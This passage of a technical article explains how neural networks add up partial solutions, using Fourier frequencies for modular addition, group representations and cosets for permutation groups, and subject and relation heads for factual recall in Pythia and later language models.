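| 14 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 42, 52 | 0.99 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 |

Five frequencies give a lead more than 1,500 times as large as a single frequency does. The largest weight in the trained network is only about 1.6 times the smallest.

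Using all five frequencies works much better than putting a larger weight on one. If all five have a weight of 6, the softmax gives the right answer a probability above 99.999%. Frequency 14 alone, with the same weight, would give it about 5%. Moving all the weight to frequency 14, for a total of 30, would raise this only to 12%, because many answers near it on the circle score almost as well.

One frequency is therefore enough to rank the right answer first in exact arithmetic, but it is "insufficient alone", by a wide margin, to reach the network's low loss with weights of a realistic size. A trained network is also not exact. If the five cosines had equal weights of 1, the 5% of variance that they leave unexplained would correspond to a typical error of about 0.36, over 200 times the lead that one frequency gives the right answer. Errors of that size would probably overturn the ranking.

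Removing one frequency at a time does not settle this, because the loss can rise sharply while the network's answer stays correct. By the calculation above, the network without frequency 41 would still put the right answer ahead by 0.99.

### The multiplication before the sum

The frequencies add up, but the two inputs do not. Writing out the cosine shows what the network needs before it can score any answer. With $w = 2\pi k/p$,

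$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Each term multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. In the $p = 6$ example, frequency 3 gives the answer $c = 0$ a logit of 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 0 or both 1, and −1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. These logits form the XOR pattern with its sign reversed. Their interaction term is $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$, so no sum of separate effects of $a$ and $b$ can reproduce them.

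No network can solve modular addition by adding a score based only on $a$ to a score based only on $b$. Suppose the logit of $c$ were $g_c(a) + h_c(b)$. For every pair, the logit of the right answer, $a + b$, would have to exceed the logit of $a + b + 1$, with both sums taken modulo $p$. Consider the sum of these differences over all $p^2$ pairs. For a fixed $a$, each of the two answers takes every value once as $b$ varies, so the $g$ terms cancel. The $h$ terms cancel in the same way for a fixed $b$. The differences therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

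Nanda and colleagues' transformer performs the multiplication in its attention and MLP layers. In two of the four heads, an attention weight that depends on both numbers multiplies the information the head copies, which yields products at a single frequency. The other two heads mainly amplify the key frequencies in the residual stream, and the MLP completes the products. The output weights then convert each frequency's result into logits and add them across frequencies, which is the only additive step. The transformer computes each frequency's contribution in a short sequence of steps, in parallel with the others.

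### How neurons of one frequency combine

A second kind of addition takes place among the neurons that share a frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied it in a simpler network with 512 neurons and no attention, trained on all the pairs for $p = 23$. Each neuron's weights settled into a cosine with one frequency. On the input side, the weight for the number $j$ was proportional to $\cos(wj + \phi)$, where the phase $\phi$ shifts the wave. On the output side, the phase was exactly doubled, so the weight for the answer $c$ was proportional to $\cos(wc + 2\phi)$.

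The doubled phase matters because of what it does to the product of input and output. He and colleagues used ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, in the experiments, and neurons that square their input in most of the theory. The squared version is easier to work out. Apart from a constant, the neuron contributes to the logit of $c$

$$\cos^2\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[2\cos(wc + 2\phi) + \cos(w(a+b-c)) + \cos(w(a+b+c) + 4\phi)\Big].$$

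Only the middle term in the brackets is useful, and it is the only one without $\phi$. If the neurons of one frequency have evenly spread phases, the other two terms average to zero. Three neurons with phases 120 degrees apart are enough. In the trained network, the phases within each frequency were nearly uniform around the circle.

He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. For the right answer, the bracket equals $2x(1+x)$, where $x = \cos(wc + 2\phi)$. This is negative for half of all phases, but it ranges from −0.5 to 4, so the neurons with a positive contribution outweigh the others. Individual neurons therefore often fail the first condition for an additive solution, that each component raise the correct logit, but whole frequencies meet it.

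The squared cosine in front also makes several frequencies necessary, because it shrinks a frequency's signal for certain pairs of inputs. With $p = 23$, frequency 1 and inputs 11 apart, the squared cosine is only 0.005, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for that pair. He and colleagues found that the 512 neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies. Adding up the useful terms over all 11 with equal weights gives $a+b$ a score proportional to $p/4$ relative to the other answers, and gives $2a$ and $2b$ half as much each (for $a \neq b$). This fits the "flawed indicator function" that He and colleagues say the network approximates, which has a signal for the right answer and smaller false signals that the network never removes.

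### Why training finds several frequencies

Morwani and colleagues (2023) explained why networks use several frequencies in terms of the margin, the smallest lead of the right answer on any input. In a simplified version of the argument, based on the cosine formula, the frequencies for $p = 113$ share a total weight of 1. A single frequency gives a lead of 0.0015. With equal shares, the five key frequencies give 0.48 and all 56 give 1.009. No other division of the weight gives a larger lead, because each cosine sums to zero over all 113 values of $d$. The wrong answers therefore average $-1/112$ however the weight is divided, and the strongest of them cannot be below that average.

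This describes the best network under a particular limit on the weights. He and colleagues note that Morwani and colleagues' analysis uses a non-standard penalty. When neurons square their inputs, a neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, as does the penalty, so the penalty for each frequency is proportional to its contribution.

Ordinary weight decay penalises the squares of the weights. Where three weight matrices multiply one another, the penalty for a contribution of size $A$ is roughly proportional to $A^{2/3}$. Doubling the contribution of one frequency therefore raises the penalty by 59%, while adding a second frequency of equal size raises it by 100%. This favours fewer frequencies with larger contributions, and may be part of the reason why Nanda and colleagues' transformers used only three to five out of 56. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda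 (2023) similarly suggest that splitting the input weights into two matrices with no non-linear step between them, as their networks do, may encourage a small number of solutions. Even so, one of their networks without attention used 13 frequencies for $p = 113$.

Tian (2024) used algebra to show how to construct complete solutions for a modified squared-error loss from partial ones, each of which meets only some of the conditions for zero loss. For example, a set of neurons whose phases cancel the $2\phi$ term but not the $4\phi$ term would be a partial solution. These constructions show that a network can combine partial solutions into a complete one, but they do not by themselves show that training will tend to produce solutions with many parts rather than few.

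McCracken and colleagues (2025) offer a third account, which compares the way frequencies work together to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 3 determine its remainder after division by 6, which is how the two frequencies in the $p = 6$ example work together. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, but its frequencies can make similar distinctions approximately. Frequency 14 gives high scores near $d = 0, \pm 8, \pm 16$ and so on, and frequency 35 gives them near $d = 0, \pm 42, \pm 29$ and so on. Few answers score well on both. If each new frequency rules out a fixed share of the remaining answers, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. This fits a network with a handful of frequencies better than the margin argument does, because the optimal network in that argument uses every frequency.

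These accounts describe which solutions are good, but He and colleagues also studied how training arrives at one. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. When these weights are small, the frequency that starts out strongest and with its input and output phases best aligned grows exponentially faster than the rest, until it dominates the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency wins. Different neurons start with different weights, so a wide layer ends up with many frequencies even if nothing pushes the network as a whole to spread them. On this account, the variety first arises from random initialisation, and weight decay later prunes what the network does not need.

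### Other learning rules

Most studies of modular addition trained their networks in similar ways, using backpropagation. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the learning rule, meaning both the method that computes the learning signal for each weight and the optimiser that turns this signal into an update. They used $p = 31$ and two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Every rule that got beyond memorisation led to the same Fourier computation. None of the networks used the alternative computation that Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023.

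The rules did differ in how many neurons took part. Sager and colleagues measured this with an effective number of neurons,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. If all 256 neurons have equally large outgoing weights, the number is 256, and if only one has any, it is 1. Backpropagation with the popular optimiser Adam gave about 154, and about 84 neurons were almost unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the signals so that every neuron received one of the same size, the number rose to 254. Average test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Deep feedback control, a method that replaces the usual gradient with the signal from a feedback controller, gave about 235.

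These networks all added frequencies together, so the algorithm does not seem to be specific to Adam. But having more active neurons is not evidence of a stronger additive motif, because the extra neurons may duplicate the work of others. The networks with more active neurons performed better after the team deleted neurons at random, as expected if some neurons were redundant. Those with fewer active neurons tolerated more deliberate pruning and learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had barely used.

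The timing also counts against a simple preference for more contributing neurons, because the general solution emerged while the outgoing weights were becoming concentrated in fewer neurons. With Adam, these weights were spread almost evenly across all the neurons when the network first fitted its training pairs. By the time accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95%, the effective number of neurons had fallen to between 59% and 67% of the layer.

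### From addition to groups

Modular addition is one case of combining two operations from a group. A group is a set of operations in which performing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, doing nothing counts as an operation, and every operation has an inverse. The rotations of a regular polygon with $p$ sides form a group, and combining two of them is addition modulo $p$. The ways to rearrange $n$ objects form another, called $S_n$. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to take two operations $a$ and $b$ from a group and output $ab$, the single operation equivalent to performing both.

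They read the networks' logits through representation theory, which describes groups using matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Its character $\chi$ is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For a representation by $n \times n$ matrices, the character is at most $n$, and it reaches $n$ only for the identity matrix. This gives a way to score a possible answer $c$. Perform $b$, then $a$, with $c$ undone first, and the combination $abc^{-1}$ does nothing exactly when $c$ is right. So the score

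$$\ell_c = \sum_\rho \alpha_\rho\, \chi_\rho(abc^{-1})$$

is highest for the right answer. For rotations, the character is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, and the formula becomes the sum of cosines from before. Each frequency is one representation.

The group $S_3$ of rearrangements of three objects shows how the parts can differ in what they can do. It contains the identity, which leaves every object in place, two 3-cycles, which move every object one place round, and three swaps of two objects. The sign representation assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Another representation assigns a $2 \times 2$ matrix to each rearrangement.

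| $abc^{-1}$ | Sign character | Two-dimensional character | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing (right answer) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One of two 3-cycles | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| One of three swaps | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sign cannot distinguish the right answer from the two 3-cycles, because a 3-cycle is a product of two swaps. The two-dimensional character distinguishes the right answer from every other answer, with a lead of 2, and adding the sign increases this lead to 3. The sum is therefore additive on the looser reading of the definition but not on the strict one, because the sign is insufficient alone while the two-dimensional character is sufficient.

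Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's main network showed the same asymmetry on $S_5$, which has 120 rearrangements. It used the sign and the four-dimensional standard representation, whose character is the number of objects a rearrangement leaves in place, minus 1. Together, the two characters explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Seven neurons were used for the sign and 119 for the standard representation, and two were never active.

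The original loss was 0.0000024. Removing the standard character from the logits raised it to 7.23, well above the 4.79 of a uniform guess. Removing the sign character raised it only to 0.0006, which still corresponds to a probability of over 99.9% for the right answer. The reverse test confirmed this result, as the network could not solve the task when restricted to the sign character.

The sign helps because it lowers the wrong answers with the highest standard character. The standard character is 4 for the right answer, 2 when $abc^{-1}$ is a swap and 1 when it is a 3-cycle. The sign is 1 for the right answer and the 3-cycles, and $-1$ for the swaps. Adding it with a weight of 0.5 gives 4.5 for the right answer and 1.5 for both kinds of wrong answer, so the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3. A larger weight does not increase the lead further, because it raises the 3-cycles as much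 as the right answer.

Another reason for the sign's presence is the order in which the network learned its representations. The main network learned the sign around epoch 250 and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. Some narrower networks later dropped the sign, which freed capacity for a more useful representation. In a separate run, the network first solved the task with the standard representation, then added a five-dimensional one, which lowered its loss further.

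Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on seven groups and found sums of characters in every network. Which representations a network used, and how many, varied with its random starting weights. Their transformers used fewer representations than their networks without attention, despite having more parameters.

### The dispute over cosets

The readout depends on how the hidden layer combines $a$ and $b$, and here researchers disagreed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda say that the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$. For the sign this is simple. If $s$ and $t$ are each 1 or −1, then

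$$|s+t| - |s-t| = 2st,$$

and two ReLU neurons can produce each absolute value. For the standard representation the evidence was less direct. The product $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11% of the variance of its neurons. About 77% reflected $a$ or $b$ separately, and 12% was unexplained. Ablating everything except the product left the loss unchanged, so the product is what the later weights use, but that does not reveal how the neurons compute it.

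In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and reached what they call completely different conclusions. They found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the rearrangements that leave object 1 in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into blocks of equal size, here according to where one object goes or comes from.

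One of their examples concerns whether the combined rearrangement $ab$ sends 5 to 1. The rearrangement $b$ first sends 5 to some place $j$, so $ab$ sends 5 to 1 exactly when $a$ sends $j$ to 1. A neuron can give each place a value, from 4 for place 1 down to −4 for place 5. It takes the value of the place that $a$ sends to 1 and subtracts the value of the place to which $b$ sends 5. The difference is zero exactly when the places match. The neuron is active when the difference is positive, and a second neuron with all signs reversed is active when it is negative. If either neuron is active, $ab$ does not send 5 to 1. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of places, and the answers together identify each of the 120 rearrangements.

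The two accounts can predict the same output. Suppose each of the 25 detectors were a perfect switch that, when active, subtracted 1 from the logits of all the rearrangements it rules out. An answer $c$ would then lose 1 for every object that it sends to a different place from $ab$. If $c$ agrees with $ab$ on $m$ objects, its logit is $m - 5$, and the standard character of $abc^{-1}$ is $m - 1$. These differ only by a constant, which does not affect the softmax. The characters can therefore fit the logits well even if no neuron performs anything like a matrix multiplication, so a good fit does not show which account is correct.

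Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, looked at the same networks again and found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The neurons of a representation project a small set of vectors onto a line, and the representation's matrices only permute these vectors. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This explains why the neurons belong to a single representation, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda said, and also why their inputs take few values, as Stander and colleagues said. If $V$ is the set of vectors and $q$ a fixed direction, the circuit computes

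$$f(c) = -\sum_{v,\,v' \in V} v^{\top}\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q^{\top}(v - v')\big).$$

The five evenly spaced vectors illustrate why the right answer wins. Let them have length 1, so that any two different ones have an inner product of −0.25. When $c$ is right, the matrix in the formula is the identity. Pairing a vector with itself would give a penalty of 1, but the ReLU factor is then zero, so the right answer incurs no penalty. When $c$ is wrong, the matrix maps some vectors to others. If the five vectors have different projections onto $q$, at least one is mapped to one with a higher projection. The ReLU factor for that pair is positive, so the wrong answer incurs a penalty.

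Wu and colleagues then tested the explanation with a program that uses it to compute a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation should give a similar figure with less computation. On $S_5$ their program ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could not obtain a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone. The weaker bounds for the other networks may mean that the explanation is incomplete, or only that the program overestimates the effect of small deviations from it.

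Despite the dispute, the evidence still supports an additive readout. Wu and colleagues find that the logits are approximately a weighted sum of several independent circuits, each with its own neurons, and the sign circuit appears in all three accounts. However, the hidden layer can no longer be described as straightforward matrix multiplication.

The coset account also changes whether the parts count as insufficient alone. The standard circuit as a whole can solve $S_5$ without help, but each of its 25 idealised detectors rules out at most 24 of the 120 rearrangements. For any pair of inputs, 20 of the detectors are active. Each active detector raises the right answer by 0.2 relative to the average logit, but it also favours 95 wrong answers. Only the right answer is favoured by all 20. At the level of individual detectors, the standard circuit is therefore an additive solution even on the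 strict reading.

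## Factual recall in Pythia

Unlike modular addition, a language model's knowledge of facts has no complete mathematical description to check a circuit against. To find out how a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", Chughtai and colleagues measured which answers each component promotes and how much worse the model does without that component. Their results are the main evidence that language models use additive solutions.

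### The prompts

Each fact in their data has a subject (the Colosseum), a relation ("is in the country of") and an attribute (Italy). For each prompt, the team also compiled one list of wrong answers that are other attributes of the subject, such as Rome, and another of wrong answers that fit the relation, such as Albania. GPT-4 supplied candidates for both lists, and the team filtered them by hand.

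The main model was Pythia-2.8b. The paper reports a dataset of 106 prompts over ten relations, but the subjects it lists for those relations add up to 93. The dataset is small because the team needed facts that the model knows and prompts with only one good answer. They excluded "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, because both "Paris" and "France" would fit. They also tried to avoid answers that the model could copy from the prompt, such as the city of the Sydney Opera House, although their table still lists that building as a subject for "is in the city of". They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the ten highest logits, and it usually ranked first.

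The results therefore describe successful recall of well-known facts, mostly with one-word answers such as sports, countries and cities.

### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. If $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on position $k$ and $x_k$ is the normalised residual stream there, the output is

$$c = \sum_k \alpha_k\, W_O W_V\, x_k,$$

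where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. With the final normalisation scale held fixed, direct logit attribution can treat each term separately. Chughtai and colleagues added up the terms for the subject's tokens and, separately, the terms for the relation's tokens. This gave them two numbers for every head and every possible answer.

The method separates positions in the text, but this doesn't separate sources of information, because earlier layers can move information about the Colosseum to the words "is in the country of". Information about the relation can't move to the subject in these prompts, because the subject comes first. The relation can change how strongly a head attends to the subject, but not the information at the subject's position.

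### Four mechanisms

In a subject head, the subject contributes more than ten times as much to the right answer's logit as the relation does, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. In a relation head, the ratio is reversed. All other heads are mixed heads. The fourth mechanism is the MLP layers at the last token of the prompt.

To see what the subject heads promote, the team placed all of a head's attention on the subject's last token and examined the resulting logits. For the Colosseum, three heads in layers 16 and 17 all ranked "Italy" first, with "Rome" among the next few words. These heads can make errors. One of the three gives "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, and a head that gives "tennis" for Roger Federer gives "fight" for the Colosseum. Subject heads also promote attributes irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one adds to the logit of "basketball" on the prompt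 "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

Relation heads promote many possible answers, whatever the subject. When the prompt asks for the country of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest relation head promotes "territory", "territories" and "countries" most. France ranks eleventh, behind England and the Netherlands. To test whether these heads depend on the subject, the team swapped the outputs of the top five between prompts about different subjects. For sports, the model did no worse on average. For countries, the probability of the right answer did not fall on average either, but the logit gap between the two subjects' answers shrank slightly.

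The MLP layers behave much like relation heads but cover a wider range of answers. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, their combined output most favours "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia", and France is not among the top 50. This describes only the MLPs' direct contribution at the last token. For some relations, they also have a substantial indirect effect that depends on the subject, which the paper does not explain.

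Two mixed heads illustrate this addition on the Colosseum prompt. The layer-23 head adds 1.26 to the logit of Italy and 0.94 to that of Rome. The layer-26 head adds 1.07 to Italy and 1.21 to Rome, so alone it would favor Rome. Together they put Italy ahead by just under 0.2. The categories of head are not sharply separated. The layer-26 head is classed as mixed, but 0.96 of its contribution to Italy comes from the subject and only 0.11 from the relation.

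### How much each mechanism matters

Among the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. These proportions varied by relation. The top ten for "is in the country of" included four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads, while seven of the top ten for "plays the sport of" were mixed.

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the total support for the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These percentages are not shares of the final logit, because the calculation omits several components that suppress it. If suppression cancelled a quarter of the support, for example, the four groups together would supply 133% of the final logit.

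The team also cut each group's direct path to the logits and recorded how much the loss rose. They reported this for eight of the ten relations.

| Relation | Original loss | Subject heads cut | Relation heads cut | Mixed heads cut | MLPs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Country of a place | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Capital city | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
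| League | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| University | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Macronutrient | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |
| Company | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| Country of a person | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |

Every cut raised the loss, and 30 of the 32 raised it by at least 67%. For the country of a place, a loss of 0.51 means that the right answer had an average probability of about 0.60 (geometric mean). This falls to about 0.17 without the subject heads' direct contributions, and to under 0.02 without the relation heads' direct contributions.

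The paper's conclusion that removing any one mechanism significantly harms the model in every case is too strong, because two of the effects are small. Cutting the relation heads lowers the average probability for macronutrients only from about 0.20 to 0.17, and cutting the subject heads lowers it for sports from about 0.51 to 0.45. Mixed heads are so common for sports that they probably supply most of the information about the player. Each of the four groups has the largest effect for at least one relation.

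### Checking the three conditions

The first condition requires independent positive contributions to the right answer. All four groups contribute positively, though two do so only weakly for one relation each. Independence is clearest between subject heads and relation heads. Most subject heads promote the same attributes whatever the question, and the swapping tests showed little sign that relation heads depend on the subject.

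Mixed heads are less independent. The team blocked the earlier words of the relation from attending to the subject and examined the part of each mixed head's output that came from the relation. For the Colosseum, Italy dropped from first place to sixteenth in one head and to seventy-eighth in another. Over 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer's rank got worse in 11, stayed the same in four and improved in three. The average drop was 167 places, or 9 without one case in which the head had already ranked the right answer below 22,000th. Some of what looks like the relation's contribution is therefore information about the subject that earlier layers moved to the relation's words.

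The second condition, that components differ in kind, holds more clearly when the components are sorted into two groups than into four. Subject heads promote attributes of the Colosseum, while relation heads and MLPs promote countries. Relation heads and MLPs favour different countries, but their effects are of the same kind. Mixed heads promote both countries and attributes of the Colosseum.

The third condition is constructive interference, and the model's highest logits are consistent with it. Albania and Rome came second and third on the Colosseum prompt, and one would expect wrong answers like these from adding a push towards countries to a push towards everything Italian. Rome is ambiguous evidence, because a component that promotes "Italy" may promote closely related words as a side effect. Less closely related answers are better evidence. On a prompt about Alan Turing's university,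 "computer science" had the 14th-highest logit in the whole vocabulary, and on one about Stephen Hawking's university, "CBE", an honour he held, came 31st. A circuit that used the relation to select only the requested fact would be unlikely to promote either.

Whether each part is also insufficient alone depends on which prompts are considered. A component whose output doesn't depend on the subject gives the same ranking for every landmark, so it can't name the right country for both the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower. A component that ignores the relation gives the same top answer for the Colosseum's country and its city. But on a single prompt, a subject head that ranks Italy first may be sufficient, so the strict version of the definition fits the task as a whole better than it fits each prompt.

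Chughtai and colleagues found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b as well, in shorter tests with two relations.

### A person with two countries

Adding works in this dataset because only one answer fits both the subject and the relation. Now suppose Anna was born in Poland and works in France. Subject heads add 3 to both countries, and relation heads add 2 to every country. On the prompt "Anna works in the country of", France and Poland tie at 5 and every other country gets 2, so the sum doesn't identify France as the answer.

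Adjusting the contributions does not help. If the subject heads favoured France for Anna, the model would give the wrong answer to "Anna was born in the country of". If the heads for "works in" favoured France for everyone, the model would give the wrong answer for Benoît, who was born in France and works in Poland. The table shows the correct country for each case.

| Question | Anna | Benoît |
|---|---|---|
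| Works in | France | Poland |
| Born in | Poland | France |

The amount by which France's score exceeds Poland's must follow the XOR pattern, so it cannot be the sum of one effect for the person and another for the question.

None of the ten relations tests this, because no subject has two answers of the same type. The people in the dataset have a sport, a league, a university or a country, and the landmarks have a city, a country and a continent.

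Theoretical work has made the same simplification. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its parameter count. They assume that no two relations share answers, as with presidents and capitals. Under that assumption, a plain sum is always enough to identify the right answer. If every answer that belongs to the subject gets 1 and every answer that belongs to the relation gets 1, only the right answer gets 2. Country of birth and country of work violate the assumption because they share answers.

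Nichani and colleagues also analysed how a simplified version of this model learns. It passes through what they call a hallucination stage, in which it uses only the relation and gives each answer its probability across all subjects. A model with only relation heads would behave in much the same way. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model with one attention layer and no MLP that divides the work as Pythia appears to. A relation head outputs the sum of all attributes of the requested type, and a subject head filters out those that don't belong to the subject. This proves that such a model can recall facts this way, but it isn't evidence that training produces this mechanism.

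### Extraction that depends on the relation

To answer the question about Anna, the relation must affect what the model takes from the subject. Suppose one head copies a person's country of work and another copies the country of birth, and each can raise a logit by up to 3. If "works in" sets their attention on the subject to 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, France gets 2.7 and Poland 0.3. If "born in" reverses the weights, Poland gets 2.7 and France 0.3. The logits are still a sum of the two heads' outputs, but the relation gates each output.

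Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed a mechanism of this kind, in which early MLP layers first gather many attributes of the subject at its last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt, where attention uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject.

They tested this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each model. To trace information flow, they stopped the last token from attending to certain positions over several consecutive layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other positions reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers came earlier. To test the first step of the account, they removed ten consecutive early MLP outputs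 at the subject in GPT-2 XL. This cut the share of subject-related words among the top 50 at that position by about 88%. Removing attention outputs instead cut it by less than 30%.

For the last step, Geva and colleagues counted how often a layer's attention output at the last token had the model's answer as its top word. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other positions reduced it to 31.5%. The MLP outputs had the answer as their top word for 31.3% of prompts. When attention extracted an answer from the subject, the answer ranked about 1,000th there on average, so the heads were not simply copying the subject's top word.

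These results show that both sources matter, but they don't establish that the relation controls the extraction. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs. If subject heads and relation heads in the same layer together rank the answer first, blocking either source would also remove it from first place. The order of the two stages doesn't establish control either, because relation heads could simply be in earlier layers. In Pythia-2.8b, two of the three main relation heads are in layers 13 and 14, while the subject heads named in the paper are in layers 16 to 22.

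Chughtai and colleagues found such control in only a few heads, all of which deal with country attributes. The clearest example is a head in layer 17 that responds to requests for a country or a city. It would not help with Anna, because both questions about her ask for a country and the head would strengthen France and Poland in both cases. The attention would have to distinguish between two relations with the same kind of answer, which the dataset never requires the model to do.

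### Information that moves before the last token

Pythia-6.9b also combines the subject and the relation in another way. A relation head in layer 26 promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan and "soccer" when it is about David Beckham, even though it attends only to the relation's words. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had moved facts about the player onto the word "sport". To test this, they blocked the relation's words from attending to the subject. The layer-26 head then promoted the same set of sports for every player and no longer favoured the right one.

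In Pythia-2.8b, relation heads generally did not favour the right answer, so the two models differ on the independence condition. In the larger model, the relation's contribution depends on an earlier step that reads the subject. The proposed explanation still includes a sum, since the word "sport" receives both a general push towards sports and an extra push towards the player's own sport. But this sum happens before the last token, and a later head has to read the result.

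An arrangement like this could in principle handle Anna's two countries. Once "works" or "born" carries information about Anna, a later MLP at that word can combine that information with the word's own non-linearly. The experiment did not test this. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the mechanisms they found may not be universal across model sizes and that larger models should have more sophisticated circuits.

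### Later models

Later studies have mostly used models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about that prediction for much larger models. But they show how much computation can precede the final sum. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest sets of layers that have to process the subject before a model can answer. They used 2,000 facts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. To test whether a layer was needed, they replaced its input at the subject with the input from a prompt about a different subject.

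Not counting the initial embedding, Llama needed about five layers on average to build the subject's representation, and Qwen needed about seven. In most cases these were early layers, and later layers no longer had to change the representation. So even if a subject head contributes its answer directly to the logits, it often reads the result of several steps that depend on one another. By this measure, Pythia's "shallow" contributions may also be deeper than the final sum suggests, although Hochman and colleagues did not test Pythia.

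Extending the search to later layers revealed a different sufficient set for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives are redundant ways of preparing the same fact and need not supply different partial answers. The method also forces the model to use them, so it is unclear whether the model normally does.

In 50.1% of cases in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, at least one layer in the main set had to pass information about the subject to later positions. This resembles the early movement of facts in Pythia-6.9b, but most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts put the relation first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The model can then take the relation into account while it processes the name, which is impossible in "The Colosseum is in the country of", where the relation comes after the subject. Hochman and colleagues saw no strong overall effect of word order, but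 few of their prompts had the subject first.

The contributions of attention and MLPs to factual recall also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important for recalling facts in GPT-based models, but finds that attention plays a larger part in Qwen-based ones. The 30% share for MLPs at the last token in Pythia is a different measurement, but it comes from one model and may not be typical.

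Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, cite additive recall as part of the current understanding and similarly split head outputs by source token. They trained linear classifiers to tell which of five relations a text expressed, using head outputs from just before the model generated the second entity. In three Llama models and one Qwen3 model, accuracy was about 90% with each head's full output and about 65% with only the part from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20%.

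Most of the usable information about the relation therefore came from other positions, as one would expect if relation heads supplied it. But 65% is well above chance, perhaps because attention to the subject depends on the relation, or because the subject alone helps predict the relation, since rivers and actors tend to have different ones. The subject's token may also contain information from earlier words, because the prompt showed the whole sentence with blanks before the model filled it in. Popovič and Färber caution that their analysis explains the classifier's decisions, not the model's computation.

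Questions with several right answers add another part to the sum. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, the models promoted all three answers and then suppressed those they had already given. After "Beijing" and "Shanghai", a model can reach "Guangzhou" by raising the scores of all three cities and lowering those of the first two. The suppressing part barely counts under the first condition, like any component that only lowers wrong answers.

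The MLPs' contribution in these models depends on an earlier component's output, whereas in Pythia-2.8b it is largely independent of the subject. When Yan and Jia stopped the last token from attending to the subject, the MLPs promoted the right answers less. Blocking attention to earlier answers made the MLPs suppress those answers less, which suggests that the MLPs amplify a signal from attention.

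Yan and Jia then examined whether promotion and suppression are separate functions. They counted a head as promoting if any of its logits for the subject or the three answers was more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer, and as suppressing if any was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that promoted more often also tended to suppress more often. Yan and Jia inferred that the two "may not be independent".

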